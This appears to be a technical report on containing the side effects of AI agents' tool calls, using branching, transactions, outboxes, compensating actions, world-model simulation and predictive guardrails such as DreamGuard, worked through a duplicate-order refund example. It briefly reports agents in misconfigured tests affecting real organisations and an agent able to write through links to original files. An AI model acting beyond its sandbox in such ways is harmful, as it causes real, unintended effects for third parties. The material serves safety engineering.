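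Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing a megabyte of changes took 2.1 milliseconds, and discarding them took 0.9. A call to a language model takes between 0.1 and 10 seconds, so branching adds almost no time to a search. Wang and Zheng measured only speed, on a single computer, and did not test whether agents solve more tasks this way.

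BranchFS captures every change to files in the folder, including changes made by shell commands such as a package installation. Some coding tools take per-file snapshots that miss these changes. However, if a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) uses an absolute path outside the branch, it leads to the original file, so an agent that writes through the link could change the original. BranchFS also doesn't manage the programs that a branch starts. Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux system call, `branch()`, to keep the programs of different branches apart, but they have not built it.

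A virtual-machine snapshot saves the whole state of a simulated computer, including its disk and memory. Unlike a copy of the files, it can restore a half-finished session in a running program. Wang and Zheng consider these snapshots too slow for agents that create and discard branches at every step.

Neither kind of copy includes anything outside the machine. If a branch sends a request over the network, deleting the branch does not recall the request.

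### Database transactions and branches

A database transaction groups several changes so that the database applies all of them or none. Until the transaction commits, the database can roll it back, and other users normally don't see its changes. A search could run a branch inside a transaction, inspect the result and roll it back.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe GoEX, an early system for executing model-generated actions. They argue that people can judge an action's outcome more easily than the code that produces it, provided they can undo a bad outcome. In one mode, GoEX keeps the database transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result. This makes the undo reliable, but other users may have to wait until the transaction ends. In the other mode, GoEX applies the change immediately and asks the model to write an operation that reverses it. GoEX tests this operation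 on a small mock database, which the model also writes. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that a model-written undo may behave unexpectedly. They report no measurements, so GoEX is evidence that the design is possible but not of how often its undo works.

An open transaction suits a search that lasts milliseconds better than one that lasts minutes. For longer searches, some database systems can create a branch, which is a copy of the database that can be changed separately while customers keep using the original. Transferring the chosen changes to the original is difficult because it may have changed since the branch was created. A branch like this shows exactly what the software would do with the state it contains, so some experiments use a cloned environment as a perfect forecast.

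### Dry runs and test accounts

An operator can copy its own database but not a payment company's. Some outside services instead offer a dry run, in which the service checks a request and reports what it would do, without doing it. Amazon's cloud services and Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, support dry runs for some commands. Patil and colleagues suggest that other services add them, so that users can preview an agent's actions before approving them.

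A dry run leaves no changes behind, so it often cannot test a sequence of actions. Suppose a shop refunds only cancelled orders. A dry run of the cancellation succeeds, but a dry run of the refund then fails, because the order is still active.

A test account can handle the sequence because it stores state. Payment companies often provide test accounts that accept the same requests as live ones but use invented card numbers and move no money. The agent can create a charge, refund it and read the new balance. This shows whether its requests are valid, but not whether a particular customer's bank will accept the refund. The operator also has to add realistic data, including order 1183, because the account does not start with it.

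### Holding back outside effects

An agent can keep an email as a draft until the search ends. A program that intercepts the agent's tool calls can delay payments and other outside effects in the same way.

*Atomix*, a program by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), groups each branch's actions into a transaction. It executes reversible actions immediately and stores a compensating action for each. It queues irreversible actions, such as emails and transfers, and sends the agent a message that the action is waiting. When the search chooses a branch, Atomix executes that branch's queued actions. For the other branches, it deletes the queues and runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

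Mohammadi and colleagues tested this in 500 trials where an email should not be sent because something goes wrong before the transaction commits: a tool fails, another branch is chosen, the data becomes out of date, a final check rejects the transaction, or time runs out.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and replay | 200 |
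| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool labelled incorrectly | 300 |

All methods in the main comparison delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older designs that also hold back emails matched Atomix's zero once the researchers adapted them to the email tool, so the benefit comes from holding emails back, not from the rest of Atomix. The result also depends on how the developer labels the email tool, because Atomix sends emails immediately if the tool is marked as reversible.

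In another test, every losing branch included an email. Atomix sent none of these emails, while systems that did not hold emails back sent all of them, which came to 200 in 200 searches with two branches each and 3,000 in 200 searches with 16 branches each.

A program that holds back effects can also check a whole branch before releasing any of it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for a chat channel. Each call is reasonable on its own, but the message may reveal the secret. The system makes local changes on a copy, keeps outside effects in an outbox, and records which earlier results each effect draws on. In 45 test workflows where an unprotected agent broke a policy, it stopped every violation before the commit, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. Rolling back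 local changes took a median of 4 milliseconds.

An agent that holds back an action does not see its result. If it queues a question to a customer and the rest of its plan depends on the answer, it has to either plan for several possible answers or send the question and resume the search when the customer replies.

Releasing the queue can also fail halfway. If a branch contains a refund and an email, the refund may succeed before the email server rejects the message. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no program above the tools can prevent this unless the tools support a joint commit, which ordinary email servers and web services do not. Atomix retries a limited number of times and then reports which effects took place.

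### One search from fork to commit

In the duplicate-order case, a search could combine these methods as follows.

1. **Fork.** The program creates two branches of the shop's database. It replaces the live payment account with a test account and the mail server with an outbox.
2. **Execute.** In one branch, the agent cancels order 1183, refunds it and writes an apology. In the other, it opens both order records, finds the gift's address, places a hold on order 1183 and writes a question to the customer.
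3. **Compare.** The scorer reads both trajectories and a list of the changes each branch would make. It prefers the branch with the hold, because the two addresses suggest that the orders are not duplicates.
4. **Commit.** The program checks that order 1183 has not changed since the fork. It then places the hold in the live database and sends the question.
5. **Discard.** The program deletes both database copies and the unsent apology. In the live shop, nobody has cancelled or refunded the gift.

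Unlike a live search, this procedure keeps the losing branch from doing damage. It does not improve the scorer, which can detect the mistake only because the other branch happened to open the order record. If both branches had cancelled the gift, the search would have committed one of the cancellations.

Atomix has the same limit. Mohammadi and colleagues gave it 22 transactions that were technically valid but wrong in content, and it committed all of them. When they added a check written for these errors, it committed none. Someone has to write such a check, and for the gift it would need to compare the two delivery addresses.

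### When the original changes before the commit

The branches show what would happen in the shop as it was at the time of the fork. If a colleague changes the gift's address or the packing run begins during the search, the chosen actions may no longer be appropriate.

A common safeguard is to give each record a version number that rises with every change. Let $R$ be the set of records that a branch has read, $v_0(r)$ the version of record $r$ when the branch read it, and $v(r)$ its version now. The program commits the branch only if

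$$v(r) = v_0(r) \quad \text{for every } r \in R.$$

Otherwise it abandons the branch, and the agent has to plan again from the current state. The check must cover the records the agent read as well as those the branch would change, because the decision to hold order 1183 also depends on order 1182, which the agent only read.

Longer searches fail this check more often. If other people change the relevant records at random, once an hour on average, the probability of at least one change is about 2% during a one-minute search and about 15% during a ten-minute search.

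Mohammadi and colleagues tested the safeguard with four simulated agents that tried to cancel or modify the same orders. Without coordination, the agents made about five conflicting changes per run. Locking an order only during each call barely helped, because another agent could change the order between the first agent's read and write. Atomix, which combines version checks with rules about the sequence of commits, had no conflicts in 100 runs. In its published pseudocode, however, the version number rises only when Atomix commits a change. If someone edited an order through the shop's website, Atomix would not detect the edit unless the operator also connected Atomix to the shop's version numbers.

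BranchFS avoids the problem by making the parent folder read-only while branches exist. When one branch commits, the others become invalid. This is practical for a coding agent with a folder to itself, but not for a shop, which cannot stop taking orders during every search.

Some changes also happen outside any system with version numbers. *AstronOS* (2026) describes another agent runtime that applies a similar check at the commit, but warns that outside tools may already have acted by then. Rejecting the commit does not reverse those actions.

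### Preventing a repeated charge

A commit can also fail without showing whether the action took effect. Suppose the program sends a refund request and the connection breaks before the response arrives. The payment company may or may not have paid the refund. If the program tries again, the customer may receive the money twice, and if it doesn't, she may receive nothing.

An idempotency key solves this problem. It is a unique label that the program attaches to the request and reuses for every retry. The payment company stores the key with the result of the first request. When it receives the same key again, it returns the stored result instead of paying a second refund.

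The key gives no protection if the program generates a new random one for each attempt. A key that includes the branch name, as Atomix's keys for file changes do, prevents repeats within that branch, but two branches that each refund order 1183 would have different keys. To allow only one refund overall, the program could derive the key from the purpose and the order number, as in `refund-1183`.

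Not every service accepts idempotency keys. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from failures, includes cases where the tool has made its change but the confirmation never arrives. Its cross-border wire transfer accepts a key, but its urgent pager call doesn't and can't be undone, so the agent risks paging someone twice if it retries and not at all if it doesn't. If a service lets the agent look up past actions, the agent can check whether the first call went through before retrying.

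### Undoing actions afterwards

Compensating actions come from database research. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, wanted to avoid long transactions that keep other users waiting. They proposed dividing such a transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, $T_1, \dots, T_n$, which can alternate with other people's transactions. Each step $T_i$ has a compensating transaction $C_i$. If the sequence stops after step $j$, the database runs

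$$T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1.$$

For example, a travel agent may book a flight and a hotel and then find no rental car. It cancels the hotel first and then the flight. The database guarantees that the sequence will either finish or be followed by compensating actions like these cancellations, but other users can see and act on the completed steps in the meantime.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use undo to let agents repair failures in cloud services. Their system measures the severity of a failure as

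$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service agreements, $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights $w_i$ are positive. Before each repair, the agent records the current state. It then executes up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity has not risen, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo program reverses them in the opposite order, and the agent can try another repair.

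STRATUS allows only actions that it can undo. It rejects other destructive actions or converts them into ones it can undo, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also tells the agent to use Kubernetes dry runs where possible.

STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two sets of simulated cloud failures. Chen, Pan and colleagues attribute much of its success on complex problems to undoing and retrying. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because STRATUS also divides the work among specialised agents. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) lists results from real use for four other cloud operations agent systems, but only benchmark results for STRATUS.

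Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that the severity, measured between repairs, never exceeds its starting value. The proof assumes that every undo is exact and that no other program changes the system at the same time. It doesn't cover the severity during a repair. In one of their examples, the agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it. The severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. Customers who needed the service in the meantime still had a worse outage.

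Undoing actions can also be less useful than it seems when tools are unreliable. Mohammadi and colleagues ran shop tasks from *τ-bench* in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Compensating actions alone led to clean results in 7% of tasks. Atomix reached 57%, and returning to a checkpoint and replaying reached 53%, a difference of one task out of 30. Simple replay was therefore about as good as Atomix for finishing tasks, but it sent 200 unwanted messages in the email test.

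If later work depends on an earlier action, undoing that action may break the later work. *DART* (2026) addresses this with a rule for which rollbacks to allow. Its experiments suggest that saved checkpoints are necessary but not sufficient for a safe partial rollback. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes attaching an identifier to every change an agent makes, across all the systems involved, so that an undo doesn't remove other agents' work. A program could then restore a snapshot in systems that keep versions and use a compensating action in the others.

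Few agent systems support rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### What a copy leaves out

The shop's tools show how much depends on who controls the affected state.

| Tool | How a search can try it | What the trial cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| `hold_order` | On a copy of the database | Whether packing will begin before the commit |
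| `cancel_order` | On a copy of the database | Whether the customer wants the order |
| `issue_refund` | In a test account | Whether the customer's bank will accept the refund |
| `send_email` | As a draft in an outbox | How the customer will respond |

A copy contains the operator's own data, but it doesn't show what a bank will decide, how a recipient will react or what a rival bidder will offer next. A company can rehearse an auction bid on a copy of its software, but the rival responds only to the real bid. Compensating for an action afterwards can also depend on other parties. *UndoBench* classes its wire transfer as compensable, yet once the money has reached another bank, the agent may need the recipient's cooperation to get it back.

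Actions on a copy can also affect the outside world by mistake. If the operator clones the shop's software with its live payment credentials and mail settings, a refund issued on the copy will pay out real money, and an apology sent from it will reach the real customer. WebOperator's parallel tab has a similar weakness. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents in misconfigured tests had affected real organisations.

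The operator should therefore disconnect a sandbox copy from the network by default and add only the connections the test needs, using test credentials instead of live ones. GoEX provides some of this isolation by running code in a container, an isolated environment on the same machine, with access only to the credentials for the service named in the user's request. This prevents an agent with a Slack task from using the customer's bank account, but the agent can still send the wrong Slack message.

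## How can an agent score a tool call without executing it?

A copy of the shop's database cannot show how a bank or a customer will respond, and for most websites an agent has no copy at all. The agent can still use a world model to predict what each candidate action would do, have a scorer rate the predictions, and execute only the action with the best rating, so the other candidates have no real effects.

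Let $o$ be the current observation, $A$ the set of candidate actions, and $\text{sim}_i(o,a)$ the $i$-th of $n$ simulated results for action $a$. The agent chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{score}(\text{sim}_i(o,a)).$$

The agent executes $a^*$, reads the real observation, and starts again with new candidates. Engineers call this procedure model predictive control. Each round starts from a real observation, so prediction errors don't accumulate from one executed action to the next.

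However, planning again only helps with mistakes that the agent can still repair. If a click opens the wrong menu, the agent can choose differently in the next round, but it can't repair a refund to the wrong person this way because the money has already left by then.

### How WebDreamer chooses an action

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, applied this rule to websites. Their agent, WebDreamer, works as follows at each step:

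1. A language model proposes several actions for the current page.
2. The model drops proposals that are very unlikely to help. Its instructions tell it to keep indirect actions that could be useful later.
3. For each remaining action, a world model describes in words how the page would change.
4. A scorer rates the predicted outcome on the scale that Koh and colleagues used: complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0).
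5. The program averages the ratings over several simulations and executes the action with the highest average.

In one example, the agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into the search box. "Electronics" receives the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it and discards the other two actions.

In the main version, GPT-4o is both the world model and the scorer. The world model describes only the changes to a web page because, as Li and colleagues point out, a page can be thousands of tokens long while a typical action alters only a few elements. The scorer is told that the predictions may be wrong, and that an implausible prediction probably means failure. With these instructions, the scorer can catch a bad simulation unless it makes the same mistake as the world model.

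### What simulation gained and what it cost

Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on 233 VisualWebArena tasks and on two sets of about 100 tasks each on real websites.

| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action per step, no search | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o as world model | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer with a small trained world model | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
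| Live tree search | 26.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

These results date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models would change the absolute figures. The missing entries matter more than those figures because WebDreamer can run on somebody else's website, but live tree search can't, since it has no way to reset the site.

On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer solved 14 more tasks than the agent without search, and live search solved six more than WebDreamer. On Mind2Web-Live, WebDreamer solved only five more tasks than the agent without search. Differences of five or six tasks could be chance, but simulation with GPT-4o helped on all three benchmarks, which is encouraging.

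WebDreamer took three to four minutes per VisualWebArena task, compared with 12 to 16 minutes for live search and a little over one minute without search. It executed an average of four to five actions per task, about as many as the agent without search, compared with 10 to 14 for live search.

WebDreamer removes the added danger of executing discarded branches, but the agent still executes four or five real actions. Simulation makes those actions safer only if the scorer detects harmful predicted outcomes. Gu and colleagues measured task success, so their results don't show whether the scorer does this.

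### Training a small world model

Calling GPT-4o for every simulation is slow and expensive, so Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller world model, Dreamer-7B. To collect training examples, a program visited about 1.2 million web addresses and clicked, hovered, typed and selected options largely at random. It took screenshots before and after each action, and a larger model described the difference. The training set contains 3.1 million examples.

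Training raised the small model's result on VisualWebArena from 17.2% to 21.9%, with similar gains on the other two benchmarks. Training on another 25,000 examples from each VisualWebArena site raised that result to 23.2%, about the same as GPT-4o. The extra training helped on the shopping and classified-ads sites but not on the forum, whose pages are long and full of text.

Dreamer-7B's training data probably includes few of the actions that matter most for safety. Clicks make up 84% of the examples, and a program that clicks at random on public pages will rarely reach a refund form. Gu and colleagues also removed potentially harmful data. More fundamentally, examples of these actions are hard to collect because someone has to execute an action to record what it does, and no shop would issue thousands of real refunds to train a model. A developer could collect them in a test account or on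 a sandbox copy instead.

### Why one step ahead worked best

WebDreamer's advantage might come from comparing several actions rather than from simulating them. To test this, Gu and colleagues had the scorer rate the candidate actions without simulating them on the VisualWebArena shopping tasks. This did slightly better than the agent without search but much worse than the full system. Writing out an action's consequences first evidently helps a model judge the action, even when the same model writes them.

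Dropping irrelevant proposals helped as well. When the program simulated every proposal, performance fell, because simulations of irrelevant actions added noise.

To look two steps ahead, the world model predicts the page after the first action, proposes a second action on that predicted page, and predicts its result. On Online-Mind2Web, horizons of one, two and three steps all beat the agent without search, but one step did best. Gu and colleagues found that the model tended to propose second actions that suited the task even when the predicted page did not offer them. For example, if the first action opened the wrong product category, the model might still propose clicking on the right product. Every first action then appears to lead towards success, so the scores no longer separate good choices from bad ones.

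The prediction format may add to the problem. Li and colleagues report that, in tests of WebDreamer's output formats, short descriptions of changes worked about as well as predicted page code at short horizons, but got worse fastest as the horizon grew.

### The duplicate order, scored

In the duplicate-order case, suppose the agent has not yet opened the record with the gift's address, and simulates three candidate actions three times each:

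| Candidate action | Typical simulated result | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | The customer gets her money back | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.83 |
| `cancel_order` | The second order is cancelled, with the refund still to come | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67 |
| `get_order` | The agent sees the full record of order 1183 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |

The agent issues the refund because the ratings measure progress towards a finished task and give no credit for checking whether the refund is right. Reading a record with `get_order` does not finish a task, so it never scores above 0.5, while the refund can score 1.

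Running more simulations would not fix this. Averaging over 300 simulations would reduce the random variation in the estimate, but they would all start from the same observation, which suggests a duplicate, so the estimate would still be wrong.

Simulating more steps has a similar weakness. The world model could simulate `get_order` and then the agent's response to the record, but it would have to invent the record's contents. It can predict that the record will include an address, but not which one. Since the complaint and the order list mention no second address, the model would probably fill in the customer's own.

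The agent can tell that it should read the record before issuing the refund if its scorer takes into account that reading the record is harmless, that the refund is hard to reverse, and that the record could change the decision. It doesn't need to guess the address to do this.

### Giving credit for finding out

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, use a scorer of this kind. Their system also predicts one step ahead, but an evaluator then gives each action a cost between 0 and 100, based on expected progress, risk and the value of the information it would bring. The system turns the costs $C_k$ into weights:

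$$w_k = \frac{e^{-C_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-C_j/\lambda}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$, which Lu and colleagues set to 10, controls how strongly the weights favor the action with the lowest cost. If the evaluator gave `get_order` a cost of 30, `cancel_order` 40 and `issue_refund` 45, their weights would be about 63%, 23% and 14%. These costs reverse the earlier order of the candidates, so the agent would probably read the record first.

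A final model chooses the action using both the weights and the predictions. It can select one of the candidates or write a new one. Writing a new action could help when all the candidates are poor, but the system executes the new action without simulating it. If that action is irreversible, a developer should require a simulation before it runs.

Lu and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse the executed action $a_t$ can be than the best possible action $a^\circ$. If $\bar{C}(a)$ is the cost that a perfect evaluator would assign, then

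$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{C}(a_t)] - \bar{C}(a^\circ) \le \delta_{\text{sel}} + \Delta_{\text{cov}} + 2\epsilon + \lambda \ln N.$$

Here $\delta_{\text{sel}}$ is how much worse the final model's choice is than the weighted average of the candidates, $\Delta_{\text{cov}}$ is how much worse the best candidate is than the best possible action, $\epsilon$ is the largest error in any candidate's predicted cost, and $N$ is the number of candidates. With three candidates, the last term is about 11 points.

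The $2\epsilon$ term makes the guarantee depend on the evaluator's accuracy. Suppose the evaluator gives the refund a cost of 45, but the true cost is 95 because the order is a gift. Then $\epsilon$ is at least 50 and $2\epsilon$ is at least 100, which is the entire scale, so the formula no longer guarantees anything useful.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on two text games. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, the system solved 65.7% of tasks in one attempt using the open model Gemma 4, compared with 20.1% for ReAct, the standard loop of reasoning and acting. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it solved slightly fewer tasks than ReAct in ScienceWorld, a game of simple experiments (32.2% against 34.4%). The system also remembers successful and failed steps, so it is unclear how much of the large gain comes from giving credit for information. A wrong action in a game also does little harm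 beyond a lost attempt.

### Simulating a whole plan

An agent can also simulate all its tool calls before executing any of them. *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) tested this with tools that use the Model Context Protocol. A planner proposes a call, a world model generates a simulated response, and the planner continues from there. When the plan is complete, the agent executes it with the real tools.

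On 24 tasks, the best version ran a Monte Carlo tree search over simulated responses and scored 44.8 overall, compared with 36.1 for ReAct. It made 2.4 real calls per task instead of 7.0, and none of them failed, whereas 22% of ReAct's calls did. But a judge model scored it lower than ReAct for fulfilling the task's requirements, at 32.8 compared with 46.8. Its higher overall score came mainly from choosing suitable tools and filling in their parameters correctly.

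The overall result reversed with a stronger planner, Claude Sonnet 4.6. ReAct scored 56.6, and the best agent with a world model scored 52.1. Ganapavarapu and Patel argue that these scores don't measure efficiency, so they added a measure that rewards successful calls and penalises making many calls. On that measure, simulation again scored higher, 61.5 to 52.9.

Making fewer calls is an advantage when calls can do damage. However, the new measure counts a harmless lookup the same as a deletion, and an agent can score well on it by attempting very little. One version scored perfectly on efficiency with about 1.5 calls per task but only 31.6 on fulfilling requirements. The experiments also don't show how the method handles irreversible actions, because Ganapavarapu and Patel leave write operations and destructive tools to future work.

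A fixed plan can fail on the duplicate order. The plan might be to open order 1183, cancel it, refund it and email the customer. Opening the order shows the gift's address in the real record, but the program still cancels the order next. The published algorithm can change the plan when a call fails, though Ganapavarapu and Patel left this option out of their tests because of its cost. It wouldn't have helped here, because `get_order` succeeds. A safer program would stop before the plan's first irreversible action and plan again from the real observations.

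### Predictions based on documentation

Some bad predictions occur because the world model lacks information about how a particular program works. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) retrieves tutorials for the task and gives them to the world model. It also has the model rank all the simulated results against each other instead of rating each one separately, which can separate candidates that would otherwise all receive a score of 0.5.

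Mei and colleagues compared the methods on 87 desktop tasks from OSWorld and 113 web tasks from WebArena, chosen because tutorials were available. The results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet were:

| Method | OSWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No tutorials or simulation | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Tutorials only | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| Simulation only (WebDreamer) | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| Both, with ranking (R-WoM) | 38.5% | 34.6% |

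On the desktop tasks, tutorials helped only when combined with simulation. They also made longer simulations more useful. R-WoM's performance improved as simulations lengthened to three steps, while WebDreamer's declined beyond two.

For tasks that had no tutorials, Mei and colleagues generated tutorials from recordings of other agents' work. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, R-WoM then solved 49.3% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 45.8% for the plain agent. WebDreamer solved only 46.4%, and with two older Claude models it did slightly worse than no simulation. Plain simulation seems to help less reliably than its first results suggested.

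In the shop, the world model could use documentation showing that the payment company offers no way to cancel a refund through its programming interface. That would help it predict the refund's consequences, and a scorer that considers risk could use the same information. But documentation describes only how the software behaves in general, so the agent still has to read the record for order 1183 to find its delivery address.

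Ranking always puts one candidate first, even when all of them are bad. If the only candidates are refunding the gift and cancelling it, ranking selects the less bad one. An absolute rating can show that neither is good enough to execute.

### Predicting whether a call will fail

Other systems predict a few properties of a tool call. *Lookahead-R* (Wu, Guo and Li, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to help agents choose from thousands of tools. For each call, the model predicts the response, how useful it would be, how likely the call is to fail, and whether the call would be instant, fast, slow or too slow. A Monte Carlo tree search then uses these predictions to favour useful tools and penalise failures and delays.

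For example, a user uploads a film poster and asks who directed the film. A search over tool descriptions ranks a text-based director lookup first. The world model predicts that the lookup will return an error because it needs the film's name, so the system chooses a tool that accepts images.

In a test with 1,000 queries, 4.1% of the selected tools produced errors. When Wu and colleagues switched off the prediction of success or failure, the rate rose to 28.3%. The system ranked tools only slightly better than the best earlier system on the hardest group of queries, scoring 91.40 out of 100 against 90.16 for placing the right tools among its first five. On queries that needed only one tool, it scored lower, 89.80 against 92.67.

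Wu and colleagues describe the predicted risk as a safety guardrail, but it measures the chance that a call fails, not the chance that it does harm. An irreversible call can do harm by succeeding. A mistaken refund for order 1183 loses the shop money for good only if the shop's software accepts it, yet Lookahead-R would probably rate that refund as useful, fast and low in risk.

### Forecasting harm before a call goes through

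A guardrail can also use a forecast to check an action before execution, however the agent chose it. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that responds to each proposed action with "pass", "hold" or "block".

In the DreamGuard paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. DreamGuard therefore keeps a compact numerical summary of the agent's trajectory and updates it with the proposed action. From the updated summary, it predicts the risk that the action causes immediate harm and the risk that the trajectory is heading towards harm. It blocks the action if the immediate risk is high. Otherwise, it holds the action if the combined risk is high.

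DreamGuard sets its thresholds using trajectories known to be safe. It takes the highest risk score from each one and picks a threshold that only a chosen share of these scores reach. With 99 safe trajectories and a target of 5% false alarms, it would use the 95th-lowest score, so five of the 99 would trigger a hold. This controls false alarms only if later trajectories resemble the ones used for calibration. The method also ignores how much harm a mistake would do, although issuing a large refund justifies a lower threshold than placing a reversible hold.

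Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and used the same thresholds on three others.

| Benchmark | Unsafe trajectories flagged | Safe trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (separate test set) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The false-alarm rate was eight times as high on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift, so an operator would need to recalibrate the guardrail for its own tools. The detection figures are somewhat inflated, because a flag counts even if it comes after the first harmful step. In a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 72.9% and preserved 90.4% of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks.

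DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds to check each call because it predicts numbers instead of writing out the consequences. SafePred, another guardrail from 2026, uses a language model to predict consequences and took 7 to 19 seconds per call in the same tests. It flagged 15% to 38% of unsafe trajectories. A competing system's developers reported these figures for SafePred, so independent tests of predictive guardrails deserve more weight.

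DreamGuard is faster than SafePred but gives a person reviewing a held action less information. SafePred's language model can produce a description of the predicted problem, while DreamGuard produces only risk scores. DreamGuard also doesn't suggest a safer action, so the agent or a person has to find one.

DreamGuard might still fail to protect the gift, despite its speed and calibration. It was trained on trajectories that end in safety violations, but an authorised agent refunding a customer who has complained looks like ordinary work. The guardrail would probably let the refund pass because nothing the agent has observed suggests that order 1183 is a gift. WebDreamer's scorer preferred the refund for the same reason.

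## How accurate are simulated results, and do agents act more safely when shown them?

Even a world model that reproduced the shop's software perfectly could approve the refund for order 1183, because its input doesn't include the gift's address. A simulated result can also be wrong because other people act in the meantime, or because errors in the model's earlier predictions carry into later ones. A better world model reduces only some of these errors, and an agent may ignore or misread even an accurate prediction.

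### Three sources of error

**State the agent cannot see.** A world model receives the observation $o$, but the real result depends on the state $s$. At best, the model can weigh every state that fits the observation by its probability:

$$P(\text{result} \mid o,a) = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\,P(\text{result} \mid s,a).$$

Suppose one in ten complaints about a double charge involves a gift. Until the agent called `get_order`, even a perfect model of the shop could only predict a 10% chance that the refund is a mistake. A language model that writes out a single result may do worse, because it will usually describe the common case and leave out the other 10%.

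Other people's actions can make a simulated result wrong. While the agent compares candidate actions, a colleague may edit the order or the packing run may begin. After a refund, the bank and the customer respond. Calling `get_order` doesn't help the agent predict these events, because no record contains decisions people haven't made yet.

Errors accumulate over the steps of a simulation. If each step is right with probability $r$ and errors are independent, all $h$ steps are right with probability $r^h$. With 95% accuracy per step, this gives 77% over five steps and 60% over ten. For all ten steps to be right 95% of the time, each step would need an accuracy of about 99.5%.

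Real simulations may be more or less accurate than this formula predicts. Some errors are harmless, such as a wrongly worded confirmation message. But after an error that matters, the model has to predict the next step from an incorrect state.

### Predicting what other people will do

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu et al., 2026) measures how other people's actions and accumulated errors affect predictions, mainly in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players secretly write orders to move armies and fleets across a map of Europe, and all the orders take effect together. Given everyone's orders, the rules fully determine the next board.

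The experiment could therefore test whether a model had learned the rules separately from whether it could anticipate the other players. Models had to predict the next board in recorded human games, given either every player's orders or only one player's.

| Model | Boards predicted correctly with everyone's orders | With one player's orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, without extra training | 40.5% | 7.5% |
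| Qwen3-8B, trained on 20,000 examples | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on 320,000 examples | 93.8% | 24.4% |

With 16 times as many examples, Qwen3-8B learned the rules almost completely but barely improved at predicting the other players' moves. In movement phases, where units compete for the same territory, it predicted 87.7% of boards correctly when given every player's orders and 1.9% when given only one player's.

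These figures count the whole board as wrong if one unit is misplaced. When each unit was scored separately, the Qwen3-8B with less training scored 84.3 out of 100 with one player's orders. However, assuming that the board would stay the same scored 81.5, so the model's predictions added little.

How much other people's actions affect the result depends on the situation. Ni and colleagues also had models predict prices on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. When the agent did nothing, giving a small trained model the other traders' orders raised its accuracy by about 22 percentage points. When the agent placed a large order, the gain was about one point. In the shop, the immediate result of `hold_order` depends almost entirely on the agent and the software, so a world model has a good chance of predicting it. The reply to an email is harder to predict because it depends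 on the customer.

In Diplomacy, errors accumulated faster than they would if each step's errors were independent. When given every player's orders and the true board, the Qwen3-8B with less training predicted the fifth step of a sequence correctly 68.8% of the time. If errors were independent, it would get five steps in a row right 15% of the time at that rate. When it worked from its own predictions, its fifth board was right 13.2% of the time. For GPT-6-Sol, the same calculation gives 6%, but the measured rate was 0.2%.

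### Plans that succeeded only in simulation

Ni and colleagues also tested whether plans made in a game simulated by a language model would work in the real game. DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, chose the agent's orders for ten phases. The language model received only these orders and predicted each new board. The researchers then replayed the orders in the real game engine against opponents who responded to the real board. The agent succeeded if it finished with no fewer supply centres (the territories players compete for) than it started with.

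| World model | Success inside the model | Success in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% |

DipNet succeeded from 65.0% of the same 500 starting positions when it played directly in the real game. The simulated plans did worse than this, although three of the four models predicted that they would do better. This may be because the simulated opponents put up less resistance than the real ones.

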